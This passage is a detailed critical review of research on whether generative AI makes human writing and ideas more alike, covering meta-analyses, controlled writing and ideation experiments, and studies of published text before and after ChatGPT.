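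*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) estimated that AI assistance reduced diversity (*g* = −0.863, 95% confidence interval −1.328 to −0.398). *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) found a small rise in similarity. A conference paper on the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports this rise as *d* = 0.334.

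These effects can be expressed as the chance that a randomly chosen AI-assisted piece is more typical of its group than a randomly chosen unaided piece is of its own. With no effect, that chance would be 50%. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, it would be about 59% with the smaller effect and 73% with the larger one.

Holzner and colleagues searched for studies up to May 2025 and found 28 on AI and creativity, but only four of these, with 1,017 participants, provided usable data on diversity. The four studies supplied six results:

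- Two come from Doshi and Hauser's experiment, apparently one for each AI group. Both would then rely on the same 95 unaided writers, so they are not independent.
- Two come from a study of advertising copy in which, according to Wan and Kalman's summary, the AI either ghostwrote the text or reviewed it. That is much heavier involvement than supplying a story idea.
- One comes from a study of research proposals.
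- One comes from a study of short stories with 59 people and 60 language models. Elsewhere in the meta-analysis, this study counts as a comparison of people *against* AI. If its diversity result comes from the same comparison, it does not measure the effect of AI assistance at all.

The six results also differ far more than chance would explain. Without the most extreme one, the average shrinks to −0.656. The estimated spread between studies is so wide that the true effect could plausibly be near zero in one setting and close to −2 in another. When results vary this much, the standard method weights them nearly equally, so the study with 59 people counts almost as much as one with several hundred.

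De Rooij and Biskjaer analyzed much more data, with 61 effect sizes from 19 studies. They used a three-level model, which accounts for results from the same study being related. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that the studies covered open-ended creativity tests, idea generation, writing and visual art, and that some compared published work from before and after AI tools became common.

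This wider mix of tasks probably explains part of the gap between the two averages. De Rooij and Biskjaer found more convergence when people solved a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, than when they did an open-ended task, such as listing uses for a paperclip. None of Holzner and colleagues' six diversity results comes from an open-ended test of that kind. Dolan attributes the greater convergence on defined problems to people relying more on the AI when the problem is specific. Alternatively, the AI's own suggestions may vary less for such problems, and comparing tasks cannot show which explanation is correct.

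De Rooij and Biskjaer's estimate deserves more weight because it draws on nearly five times as many studies and handles related results properly. Their checks also suggest that a tendency to publish only positive findings does not explain it. Holzner and colleagues had too few diversity results to run such checks. Still, 0.334 is an average over very different tasks, and the effect on a company's brainstorming session could well be larger. Both analyses found that AI assistance tends to reduce diversity, but they provide little evidence about why. Experiments that changed what the AI did are more useful for answering that question.

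### Ideas from ten personas

Wan and Kalman suspected that the stories in the original experiment converged because everyone's ideas came from the same prompt. They gave GPT-4 the experiment's request for an adventure on another planet 30 times, and the resulting plots had an average pairwise similarity of 90.99 on the 100-point scale.

They then had another OpenAI model, o1-preview, invent ten personas with different cultural backgrounds, thinking styles and tastes, and asked GPT-4o (May 2024 version) to write plots as each of them. One plot by "Carlos from the Caribbean", who likes comedy, was about a hotel that floats off into space. "Elena from North America", who is entrepreneurial and reads graphic novels, was the least distinctive. Plots by the same persona had an average similarity of 87.41, compared with 82.93 for plots by different personas.

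The personas may not be the only reason the new pool of plots was more varied. Wan and Kalman also used GPT-4o instead of GPT-4, and they asked it for 31 plots at a time, which makes it easier for a model to avoid repeating itself. For the question of what causes convergence, though, it matters only that the pool was more varied.

When writers were offered these plots, the convergence disappeared. Wan and Kalman analysed 97 stories: 32 by unaided writers, 33 by writers with access to one plot and 32 by writers with access to up to five. On the original similarity measure, scores were 0.49 points lower with one plot and 0.36 points lower with up to five than with no help, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. In one analysis of individual pairs of stories, the one-plot group was significantly more varied than the unaided group (p = 0.019). A more cautious analysis, which used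 one average per story, showed no significant difference among the groups (p = 0.103), so the evidence that AI increased diversity is weak.

The experiment had so few writers that it could have missed convergence by chance. Its statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference as large as the one it observed, was 55.4%, compared with 96.9% for Doshi and Hauser's. Wan and Kalman estimate that they would have needed about 165 people to reach the usual target of 80%.

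The margins of error, estimated from the reported p-values, allow for a rise in similarity of up to about 0.45 points for the one-plot group and 0.6 for the five-plot group. Both limits are below the rises of 0.87 and 0.72 in the original experiment. The result is therefore evidence against convergence as large as in that experiment, but it doesn't rule out a smaller amount.

A stronger test would have included a group that received ideas from the original prompt. The comparison is instead between two experiments that differ in their participants and AI model as well as in the variety of the ideas. Writers who ignored the plots would not have converged either, and the similarity scores don't measure how much the writers used them. In the blending model of the previous section, even varied suggestions reduce the differences between people. If diversity really held steady, these writers were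 probably not just averaging the plots with their own ideas.

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* provides further evidence that the variety of the source matters. In most of its settings, co-creation with an AI agent that mixed several ways of responding led to more diverse work than with an agent that had only one. In several cases, diversity was highest when only some of the work drew on the AI, perhaps because the pool then contained ideas developed both with and without it.

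### Questions, suggestions and rewriting

An AI can also contribute without supplying the idea. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked 486 people to find new uses for parts of a car, such as its cameras, sensors and lights. One group worked without AI, and four groups used GPT-4.1 (April 2025 version) in different ways:

- In the question group, the AI offered facts about car parts and analogies from other fields. Once the person had chosen an idea, it asked questions to help develop it.
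- In the suggestion group, it proposed three alternatives to the person's first idea, and then three ways to develop the chosen one.
- In the rewriting group, people typed an idea of at most ten words and the AI turned it into a finished proposal, which they could then edit.
- In the plain chat group, people used the chatbot however they liked.

Four people from a car manufacturer's innovation department rated the quality of the final ideas on seven-point scales. The diversity score is each idea's cosine distance from the centroid of the other ideas in its group.

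| Group | Diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.379 | 2.96 |
| Plain chat | 0.378 | 2.70 |
| No AI | 0.343 | 2.68 |
| Suggestions | 0.333 | 2.78 |
| Rewriting | 0.309 | 3.11 |

The rewriting group produced the best ideas, but also the most similar ones. The planned tests of diversity compared the AI groups with each other, and the question group's ideas were more diverse than the rewriting group's by 0.76 standard deviations. A rough calculation from the reported averages suggests that, compared with the group without AI, diversity was about 0.4 standard deviations higher in the question group and about 0.4 lower in the rewriting group.

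The conversations suggest why. The researchers read 20 from each AI group. In this sample, 90% of people in the rewriting group accepted the AI's version without adding anything, while everyone in the question group added something substantial of their own. One person first proposed using car cameras for video calls, then changed the idea to a security system after the AI mentioned that such cameras can work in low light and infrared.

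This seems to conflict with the metaphor experiment described earlier, in which variety did not fall when people came up with the ideas and AI refined them. The ten-word limit may explain why. Maier and colleagues set the limit so that the AI would do most of the creative work. People in the rewriting group therefore contributed little more than a starting point.

The limit also complicates another of the study's results. Maier and colleagues compared each person's first idea with the final version and found that diversity fell by 0.09 in the rewriting group and rose by 0.07 in the question group. But before the AI had changed anything, the rewriting group's ideas were 0.13 further from their group's average than the question group's were from theirs. Random assignment should have made the groups about equally diverse at that point. The most likely explanation is that very short texts look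 less alike. If so, some of the later fall occurred because the AI made the ideas longer.

A follow-up experiment with 640 people removed this difference by limiting every first idea to 15 words. The task was to invent a product for British university students that would cost less than £40. One-step rewriting again produced the least diverse ideas of any AI group. But this time suggestions led to more diverse ideas than questions did, exceeding one-step rewriting by 1.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.39 for questions. A new group, in which people chose among several AI rewrites, produced ideas about as diverse as the question group's.

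The two experiments therefore don't show that questions preserve diversity better than suggestions do. Even the question group received facts and analogies from the AI, so questions weren't tested alone. Diversity consistently falls most when the AI writes the final version in one step and people hardly change it. In the blending model, this puts nearly all the weight on the AI's contribution.

In the first experiment, perhaps most surprisingly, people who used plain chat, as most chatbot users do, produced ideas at least as diverse as those of people working alone. In the follow-up, plain chat led to more diverse ideas than questions did, by 0.48 standard deviations. Maier and colleagues think some of these ideas may have been diverse because they strayed from the task. Their quality was also no better than that of unaided ideas. But people in these groups wrote their own prompts, which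 Doshi and Hauser's writers could not do. A button that sends the same request for everyone may produce more convergence than ordinary use of the same model.

### Two assistants instead of one

*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on longer pieces of writing. Participants wrote one argumentative and one creative essay, each with a target of 200 to 300 words. One group worked alone. A second had one assistant, either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6, which commented briefly on the draft and answered questions. A third had both models at once, in different roles. For the argumentative essay, one model raised counterarguments and the other commented on logic and evidence.

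To compare ideas rather than just wording, the researchers had another model extract three to five key points from each essay, then measured how similar the points' embeddings were. This reduces the problem of longer texts looking more alike. However, the average similarity appears to include pairs of points from the same essay, so it partly reflects how varied each person's own ideas were.

Average similarity was 0.735 for people working alone, 0.748 for those with one assistant and 0.737 for those with two. The increase with one assistant was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but the increase with two was not (p = 0.950). Kumar and colleagues conclude that two assistants preserved more diversity than one, but the evidence for this is only suggestive, because the direct comparison gave p = 0.065, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Only 247 of the 419 people recruited produced two usable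 essays, and the researchers suspect that many of the others were automated respondents.

Even if the benefit is real, it could come from the second model, the specialised roles or the extra feedback. The use of different models is probably the least likely explanation. Each person in the single-assistant group was randomly given either GPT-5.2 or Claude, so the group used both models, yet its members' ideas still converged. Wenger and Kenett also found that models from different companies tend to give similar answers. The roles seem a more likely explanation, because a model that has to raise objections will say different things from one that comments on evidence. A group with one model in both roles would help test this.

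People with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused, and one participant complained that suggestions popping up from both models were distracting. Essay quality improved by a similar amount with one assistant or two, though the quality ratings came from GPT-5.2, which had also helped some of the writers.

### What the unaided group didn't read

Everyone in these experiments typed their answers, so typing alone cannot explain why people with AI converged more than people without it. But the AI groups also read more. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, a writer who requested all five AI ideas read 15 sentences about the assigned setting before writing eight sentences of their own, while unaided writers read only the instructions. In the experiments with chatbots, people also exchanged messages with the chatbot and could react to its replies.

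Reading other people's ideas can make writers' ideas more alike even without AI. Dolan reports that De Rooij and Biskjaer see a resemblance between this effect and fixation, the long-established psychological finding that seeing examples constrains the ideas people have afterwards. If the unaided writers had read a few story ideas by the same human author, their stories might have converged as well. Doshi and Hauser found that stories resembled the ideas their writers had seen, which fits this explanation as well as it fits one specific to AI.

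The amount of text probably isn't the whole explanation. Wan and Kalman offered their writers plots as long as the original ones and didn't find the same convergence. Maier and colleagues' question and plain chat groups exchanged plenty of text with the AI, yet their ideas remained diverse. The content of the text, and how much of it ends up in the final work, seem to matter more. But comparing AI users with unaided people can't show whether equally narrow suggestions from a person or a book would have had the same effect. Testing that requires a control group with another source of ideas, such as a search engine or the deck of cards that Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) compared with ChatGPT in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*.

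## Experiments on writing: AI that completes, drafts or edits

Doshi and Hauser's writers could read the AI's story ideas but could not copy them, whereas most writing tools put the AI's words straight into the text. Two people's essays can then become more alike because both contain passages by the same model, even if neither person has changed how they write. To distinguish this effect from a change in how people write, a researcher has to know who wrote which words.

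### Five continuations to choose from

In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced writers and recorded every keystroke as they wrote 300 argumentative essays of roughly 300 words each. The essays addressed ten questions, such as which things students learn at school are most important. In each session, a writer produced one essay alone, one with GPT-3 (davinci) and one with InstructGPT (text-davinci-003), each on a different topic. GPT-3 is a base model, whereas OpenAI had trained InstructGPT further on human feedback. With either model, pressing Tab brought up five continuations, which the writer could accept, edit or ignore.

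With either model, writers asked for suggestions nine or ten times per essay and accepted one about 70% of the time, and the model supplied about a third of the characters. But only InstructGPT made the essays clearly more alike.

| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters written by the model | none | 36% | 32% |
| Overlap between essays' key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
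| Distinct key points, as a share of all key points | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Distinct five-word phrases, as a share of all such phrases | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

GPT-3.5 summarised each essay as a short list of key points. The overlap score, Rouge-L, runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order.

The contrast between the two models is more informative than the comparison with writing alone, because people in both AI conditions typed in the same editor, read about as many suggestions and kept about as much machine text. Typing and reading therefore can't explain why the InstructGPT essays were more alike than the GPT-3 essays. The similarity of the suggestions can explain it, since the five continuations that InstructGPT offered at one time had an average overlap of 0.20, compared with 0.11 for GPT-3's. In the blending model, the suggestions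 had the same weight in both conditions but a lower variance with InstructGPT.

On the key-point measure, essays written with GPT-3 scored 0.004 higher than solo essays, and those written with InstructGPT scored 0.012 higher. These figures imply that two-thirds of InstructGPT's effect came from its differences from GPT-3, but I wouldn't rely on that fraction because the 0.004 could easily be zero. The two models may differ in more than the feedback training, since OpenAI released them more than two years apart. The significance tests also wrongly treat the essays' scores as independent.

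Padmakumar and He then separated the writers' words from the model's, and their results suggest that the added similarity came from InstructGPT's text. They credited each word to the writer or the model, depending on which had supplied most of its characters, and measured how often five-word phrases recurred. The writers' own phrases recurred about as often with either model as in solo essays, while InstructGPT's phrases recurred noticeably more. They also matched each key point to the closest sentence and credited it to the main source of that sentence. The writers' key points were no more alike with InstructGPT than with GPT-3, but InstructGPT's key points were more alike than GPT-3's.

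A keystroke log misses a model's influence when someone reads a suggestion, rejects it and then types the same argument in their own words, because that person is counted as the argument's sole author. The comparison of key points also leaves out the solo essays, because a writer's points in an essay written with a model are only part of what that person might have said alone. The comparison would therefore have missed any influence on the writers' ideas that was equal for both models.

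### Autocomplete in India and the United States

Inline autocomplete supplies a larger share of the text. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 60 people in India and 58 in the United States wrote four short pieces in English. Three were about their favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Whenever they paused, 65 randomly chosen participants saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. They accepted only 12% of the suggestions, but there were so many that the AI wrote 53% of the average Indian text and 42% of the average American one.

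Without AI, texts by an Indian and an American on the same topic had an average cosine similarity of 0.48. When both writers used AI, it was 0.54, a rise of 0.44 standard deviations. Similarity also rose within each country, by 0.26 standard deviations among Indians and 0.33 among Americans. The reported p-values were calculated as if every pair of texts were independent, so the effect sizes are more informative.

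Writing from the two countries could become more similar because Indians moved towards Americans, Americans moved towards Indians, or both, so Agarwal and colleagues compared texts when only one group had AI. Indians' AI-assisted texts were closer to Americans' unaided texts by 0.22 standard deviations, while Americans' AI-assisted texts were closer to Indians' unaided texts by only 0.12. The researchers conclude that the AI drew Indian writers towards American style. The difference is consistent with that conclusion, but Indians also took more of their text from the AI, which by itself would move their texts further.

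GPT-4o's suggestions make a pull toward American writing more plausible. The first food it proposed was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Indian writers mostly ignored these suggestions. Three of the 36 with AI named sushi, compared with none of the 24 without it, and the share who chose Christmas was almost the same (14% with AI and 13% without). AI seems to have changed how they described their subjects more than which subjects they chose. In the paper's example, an unaided essay on Diwali describes worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. The AI-assisted essay also mentions lamps and fireworks, but much of it is about family gatherings, gifts and warmth.

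The researchers also trained a classifier to guess a writer's country from a text's embedding. On the emails, its accuracy fell from 83% without AI to 60% with it, only slightly better than always guessing the larger national group, which would have been right about 55% of the time in either condition. Corrected grammar doesn't appear to explain the drop, because AI reduced errors by a similar amount in both countries. Stock phrases probably explain part of it, since the suggestions for the email most often contained "finds you well" and "request a two-week".

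None of this shows that the Indian participants themselves wrote in a more American way. The similarity scores and the classifier used whole texts, including the parts GPT-4o wrote, which made up about half. Because the software logged which characters came from GPT-4o, the same classifier could be run on only the characters that people typed, which would help settle the question.

### A chatbot that can write the whole draft

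People writing with a chatbot can have it generate none of their text, all of it, or anything in between. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. An earlier version, *How LLMs Distort & Transform Our Language*, reported on 50 users. They randomly gave 55 of the 100 access to GPT-4o mini and let them use it however they liked. Of these, 28 were light users, who said the AI had generated less than 40% of their text and whose transcripts supported this. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

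On a two-dimensional map of the essays' embeddings, the heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster in a region with no unaided essays, while the light users' essays were scattered among the unaided ones. The heavy users' essays were also 69% more likely to be neutral on the question. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than unaided writers rated theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays.

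The study randomly assigned access to the AI, but participants chose how heavily to use it. Someone with no strong view about money may be more willing to let a chatbot write the essay, and would have written a neutral one anyway. A neutral essay also doesn't show that its writer became neutral. The map is weak evidence too, because t-SNE, the method used to make it, can exaggerate the gaps between clusters. Still, as in Padmakumar and He's result, essays look unusual and similar to each other where the model wrote most of the words.

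People in paid experiments may have little reason to avoid sounding like everyone else. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* tested the effect of paying people for originality. In one trial, 200 people wrote stories of 250 to 350 words, and in another, 400 wrote pitches of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. A random half of each group could use GPT-5-mini and had to prompt it at least once. Separately, half were told that bonuses would go to the most original entries, and half that their bonus would depend on technical quality.

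Most participants with AI asked it for at least one complete draft (91% of story writers and 83% of pitch writers). The table shows how much more alike the AI-assisted texts were than unaided texts written for the same kind of bonus. Each figure is a difference in average cosine similarity, using one of the study's seven embedding models.

| Text and bonus | First AI draft | Final text | Share of the excess that remained |
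|---|---|---|---|
| Story, originality | 0.221 | 0.043 | 20% |
| Story, quality | 0.196 | 0.062 | 32% |
| Pitch, originality | 0.157 | 0.030 | 19% |
| Pitch, quality | 0.173 | 0.117 | 68% |

The margins of error in the last column are about 20 percentage points either way. Even so, an experiment on raw AI drafts would clearly make people's finished work seem much more alike than it is. In three of the four groups, writers removed most of the excess similarity by editing the draft or asking for another. Some usually remained, and across both trials, AI-assisted texts were significantly more alike than unaided ones in 19 of 28 comparisons using embeddings.

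Paying for originality made AI-assisted pitches more varied on six of the seven embedding measures. In the smaller story trial, the estimates were mostly in the same direction but not significant. The comparison between bonuses doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding originality. The originality bonus was also a competition for scarce prizes, while the quality bonus for pitches rewarded covering the product's details, which pushes everyone towards the same content. Unaided pitches were also more varied under the originality bonus on three of the seven measures, so the effect isn't only due to writers resisting AI. In an exploratory test, the effect was significantly larger among AI users on three measures.

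To measure how much the AI users borrowed, the researchers searched each final text for runs of words that had appeared earlier in the AI's replies, excluding any that the person had typed first in the prompt. In the median pitch, 87% of three-word runs came from the AI under the quality bonus and 67% under the originality bonus. Those shares are probably somewhat high, because pitches for the same camera will share some short phrases by chance. A second version of the measure also counted sentences close in meaning to one of the AI's, which keystroke logs can miss. The two versions correlated at 0.89 or more, so the people who borrowed the most meaning were largely those who borrowed the most wording.

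People who were paid to be original kept less of the AI's text. Spending more time on prompts seems to have helped less. Story writers offered the originality bonus spent up to 50% longer on their prompts than those offered the quality bonus, with no matching gain in diversity. People with more experience of using AI for writing tended to keep more of its text.

When the researchers split the AI users at the median share of AI text, the stories in the lower half were about as varied as unaided stories on most measures, and most of the extra similarity was in the upper half. One would expect this if only the AI-written text had become more alike. But people chose how much AI text to keep, and those who kept little may already have been more original writers. The split worked less well for pitches, because many people in the lower half had still kept a lot of AI text.

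### Asking for an edit

Abdulhai and colleagues tested AI editing on 86 student essays about self-driving cars, which other researchers had collected in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had written a draft, received comments from a human expert and revised it. Abdulhai's team gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared each model's revision with the student's own.

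The models' revisions moved the embeddings of the essays much further than the students' revisions did, and all in roughly the same direction, while the students' small shifts went in many different directions. The models also replaced far more of the vocabulary. On a measure of how much word frequencies change, students typically scored 0.2 to 0.3, Claude Haiku averaged 0.48, and GPT-5-mini reached nearly three times the students' level.

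Even when told to make only necessary corrections, the models still cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and added 40% to 87% more adjectives, whereas students rarely changed the frequency of any part of speech by more than 5%. One student argued that America was not ready for self-driving cars because the perks did not outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku, asked to fix the grammar, kept the conclusion but wrote that the *drawbacks* did not outweigh the *benefits*, which supports the opposite conclusion.

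If editing moved every essay the same distance in the same direction, the essays would stay just as far apart, so a shared direction does not by itself show convergence. Homogenisation would mean a smaller spread after editing, which the maps of the revised essays suggest, but less directly than a measurement of the spread would.

Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, measured how AI rewriting changed the spread of essay scores. They took 1,375 student essays on car-free cities and the US Electoral College and had GPT-5-mini rewrite each one under three prompts. The minimal prompt asked it to improve the essay. The structural prompt asked for a stronger argument, counterarguments and better links between paragraphs. The delegating prompt told it to rewrite the essay in its own way. GPT-5 then scored all the essays from 1 to 5 on several features.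 The table shows how the variance of the scores changed after rewriting.

| Feature | Minimal prompt | Structural prompt | Delegating prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Range of perspectives | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

The essays converged most clearly in cohesion. Under the minimal prompt, average cohesion rose from 2.09 to 4.07 in the least cohesive third of the essays and from 3.49 to 4.12 in the most cohesive third. A teacher might well welcome this change, since it was mostly weak essays catching up.

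Inoshita and colleagues put the most stress on the reversal in depth of argument, which they take as proof that homogenisation depends on how people use AI and is not built into it. I think the scoring scale may explain some of the reversal. Under the minimal and delegating prompts, the average depth was almost exactly 3, which leaves little variance if nearly every essay scored 3. Under the structural prompt, the average was 3.36, which suggests a mixture of 3s and 4s. That would increase the variance even if the essays were no more different in substance. The scores also describe an essay's form, not its position.

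Despite the title's reference to student thinking, no student used AI in this study or in the experiment with revised essays about self-driving cars. Both experiments show how a model changes a text when the writer doesn't review its edits. A student who read the edits might have rejected many of them. GPT-5-mini also drafted the stories and pitches discussed above, and the writers who revised those drafts removed much of the similarity in them.

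### One human stage in an AI chain

The experiments so far suggest that diversity depends on how many of the words the AI wrote, but *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that this is the only factor. The study divided the writing of a short story into six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. A different person or a fresh copy of GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, handled each stage and passed the result on. The final data include 333 people and 427 versions of stories, written from four prompts.

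All-human chains produced much more diverse stories than all-AI chains. The average cosine distance between stories from the same prompt was 0.53 for humans and 0.19 for AI. Independent readers rated the AI stories as more creative (5.10 versus 4.35 on a seven-point scale). Another model, Grok 4.6, labelled what each contributor had done to the story. People more often dropped or transformed parts of the plot, while GPT-4 Turbo mostly paraphrased and elaborated. Paraphrasing made up 44% of GPT-4 Turbo's operations.

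The researchers then gave people one role in an otherwise automated chain. People who planned or revised the story increased diversity much more than people who wrote the draft or reviewed it. Readers found the stories less creative when people revised them, but not when people planned them. The diversity that planning added lasted through all the later AI stages.

In the chains with a human planner, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the draft and both revisions, and so almost all of the final wording. The stories still differed from one another more than those from all-AI chains did. In the chains with a human writer, a person wrote the entire draft, but worked from an AI's plan, and an AI then revised the draft twice. This added less variety than a human planner did. The share of words that come from the model therefore doesn't fully predict how alike texts will be. It also matters who chose the subject,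 as in the metaphor experiment.

This may help reconcile the results on drafting and editing. A person who brings a specific idea to a chatbot can get back mostly machine-written text that still differs from other people's, at least in content. Someone who asks for a draft with nothing particular in mind gets roughly what everybody else gets. However, Li and colleagues did not test ordinary chatbot use, and their measure of diversity mainly reflects what a story is about and captures little of how it sounds.

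To limit the human chains to stories people had written themselves, the researchers discarded 40 of the 467 stories they had collected, some because the text had appeared without any typing. Several people in different chains had also submitted the same story about a dragon and a world without pain, which had nothing to do with the prompt and probably came from an outside source.

Stories in the all-human chains also became less diverse with revision. The average distance between them fell by 0.11 from the draft to the second revision, while in the all-AI chains it rose by 0.02. In one human chain, the draft was about a young man asleep on a bench. The next person turned him into an AI waking up to its first conscious experience, which was much closer to the prompt, and readers liked the new version better. People who revise one another's writing to suit the same prompt can evidently converge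 without AI.

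## Changes in published text and in speech since 2022

In the writing experiments, researchers chose the tasks. To find out whether everyday writing has become more alike, researchers compare texts from before and after 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Comparing text from before and after ChatGPT's release helps separate the effects of AI from the effects of writing. People typed their stories, articles and applications in both 2019 and 2024, so typing and reading on a screen can't explain a change between those years. But the change could have many other causes. A forum may attract new members, its moderators may start deleting odd posts, or a research field may settle on one topic. The comparison is more convincing if the change began no earlier than ChatGPT's release and didn't appear in a similar setting where people lacked access to it.

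### Stories, local news and research abstracts

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this kind, covering more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version in August 2026. Sourati and two of his co-authors also wrote the *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* article that makes the broadest claim about homogenisation.

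Most of the texts come from three sources: 318,490 stories from a Reddit forum where people respond to writing prompts, 379,583 articles from a network of US local news sites called Patch, and 80,238 abstracts on computational linguistics and computer vision from arXiv, where researchers post papers before publication. The researchers scored the complexity of each text's writing and calculated how much the scores varied within each month. A fall in this variance means that writers' styles are becoming more similar in complexity, but it doesn't show whether their plots or arguments are also becoming more similar.

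They then fitted a line to the monthly variances, allowing it to jump when ChatGPT came out and to change its slope afterwards.

| Texts | Trend before ChatGPT | Jump at release | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts | Falling | None detectable | Falling faster |
| Local news | Rising slightly | Sharp fall | Falling (p = 0.049 for the change) |
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | None detectable | Falling |

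Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* reported that diversity of style "dropped sharply" after ChatGPT's release, but only local news shows a sudden drop. That drop is also the hardest to attribute to AI, because people took up ChatGPT gradually and its effect should have grown over months. A new editor or a change in the site's software could cause a sudden drop. The local news data end in November 2023, so the trend after ChatGPT's release is based on only one year.

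The variance of research abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT was released. By the model's estimates, it then fell nearly three times as fast. ChatGPT may have caused the acceleration, but whatever started the decline may also have sped up.

To connect the trends with AI use, the researchers ran every text through Binoculars, a detector that flags writing that a language model can easily predict. They then tested whether the share of flagged texts in earlier months helped to forecast the variance better than its own history alone. It did for abstracts and Reddit stories, but not for local news. The Reddit result is fragile because each forecast uses 20 months of history, which requires estimating about 40 coefficients from 63 months of data, and ChatGPT had existed for only 24 of those months.

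If people's writing became more conventional for reasons other than AI, it would also become easier to predict, and the Binoculars detector might flag more of it. The flagged share and the variance could then change together even if AI played no part. This is unlikely to explain a large rise in flagged texts, because Binoculars wrongly flags fewer than 1% of human texts in benchmark tests, but it could affect small monthly changes.

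### Polishing texts from before ChatGPT

Sourati and colleagues avoided these problems in a second study by having three models rewrite 1,000 of the Reddit stories and 1,000 of the abstracts, all written before ChatGPT was released. The original and rewritten texts therefore have the same authors and topics. The table shows the change in the variance of writing complexity under two of the prompts, calculated from the reported variances.

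| Model | Abstracts, rephrased | Abstracts, grammar corrected | Stories, rephrased | Stories, grammar corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −22% | −21% | −31% | −25% |
| Gemini Pro | −21% | −18% | −16% | −24% |
| Llama 3 70B | −29% | +23% | −51% | −24% |

The paper summarises the effect as a 21% to 50% reduction in variance, but two of the declines in its table are smaller than that, and abstracts became more varied when Llama corrected their grammar. Using variance also makes the effect look larger than it would on the original scale, because a 50% fall in variance reduces the standard deviation by only 29%, and a 21% fall reduces it by only 11%. Still, eleven of the twelve changes are declines.

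The rewrites mostly kept the meaning of the originals, as measured by embedding similarity, with 87% of scores above 0.95. Embeddings can miss small but important changes, such as Claude Haiku's accidental reversal of the student's argument about self-driving cars, so the scores are better evidence that the subject stayed the same than that every claim did.

The researchers also tested whether polishing a text hides its author's traits. They trained classifiers to predict authors' known traits from their original essays, social media posts, political speeches and other texts, then applied the classifiers to rewritten versions. Accuracy, measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.06 on average.

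The classifiers were not much better than guessing before rewriting, so even a small drop in score removed much of their advantage. For gender, the score fell from 0.694 to 0.623. Random guessing would have scored 0.495, so rewriting removed 36% of the classifier's advantage over guessing. The same calculation gives losses of 39% to 52% for personality, political affiliation, empathy and moral values, and 85% for age group. Rewriting also skewed the errors, making the classifiers more likely to guess that the author was older, male or a Democrat.

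Some of the information may have survived in a form that these classifiers couldn't use, because they were trained only on unpolished writing. A classifier trained on polished texts might find other cues. The evidence on individual cues is also mixed. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the study, lists the link between pronouns and extraversion among those that LLMs weakened. That correlation fell only from 0.064 to 0.055, though it was no longer statistically significant. Women's tendency to use more negative-emotion words than men shrank much more, from 0.25 standard deviations to 0.09.

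### More varied words, more similar texts

Other features of style can change in the opposite direction from complexity. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements that 372,793 applicants to US universities wrote before or after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used more varied words but contained less diverse ideas. Sentences within each essay were closer in meaning, and so were essays by different applicants. Raters still judged the later essays more creative, even when they considered many essays together, apparently because of the vocabulary.

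*LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, an earlier account of the same research, reports that the data came from four universities and that the shifts were especially strong among racial and linguistic minority applicants. One possible reason is that applicants who were less sure of their English used ChatGPT more. Another is the US Supreme Court's June 2023 decision, which ended race-conscious admissions but left applicants free to write about how race had affected their lives. That may have changed what minority applicants wrote about. Moon and colleagues also ran three controlled experiments in which AI use produced the same combination of richer vocabulary and more similar ideas. The experiments make AI a plausible cause of the trend but don't show how much of it AI caused.

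The split between words and ideas helps explain the best-known null result. *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization* (Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich, 2025) compared roughly 30,000 online news articles from 2018 with a similar number from 2024. Words characteristic of LLM output rose by about half, from 0.230% to 0.347% of the text, but vocabulary did not become less varied. Two measures of variety changed by about as much as they differed between random halves of the same year's articles, and a third showed more variety.

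Like the type-token ratio, the three measures describe the variety of words within one article, not the differences between articles. Fitterer and colleagues suspect that their measures are unsuitable for detecting a loss of diversity across a large collection. Their result is good evidence that news articles haven't become more repetitive, but weak evidence about whether they have become more alike. The study also compares only two years, so it can't show whether the rise in LLM-favoured words began with ChatGPT.

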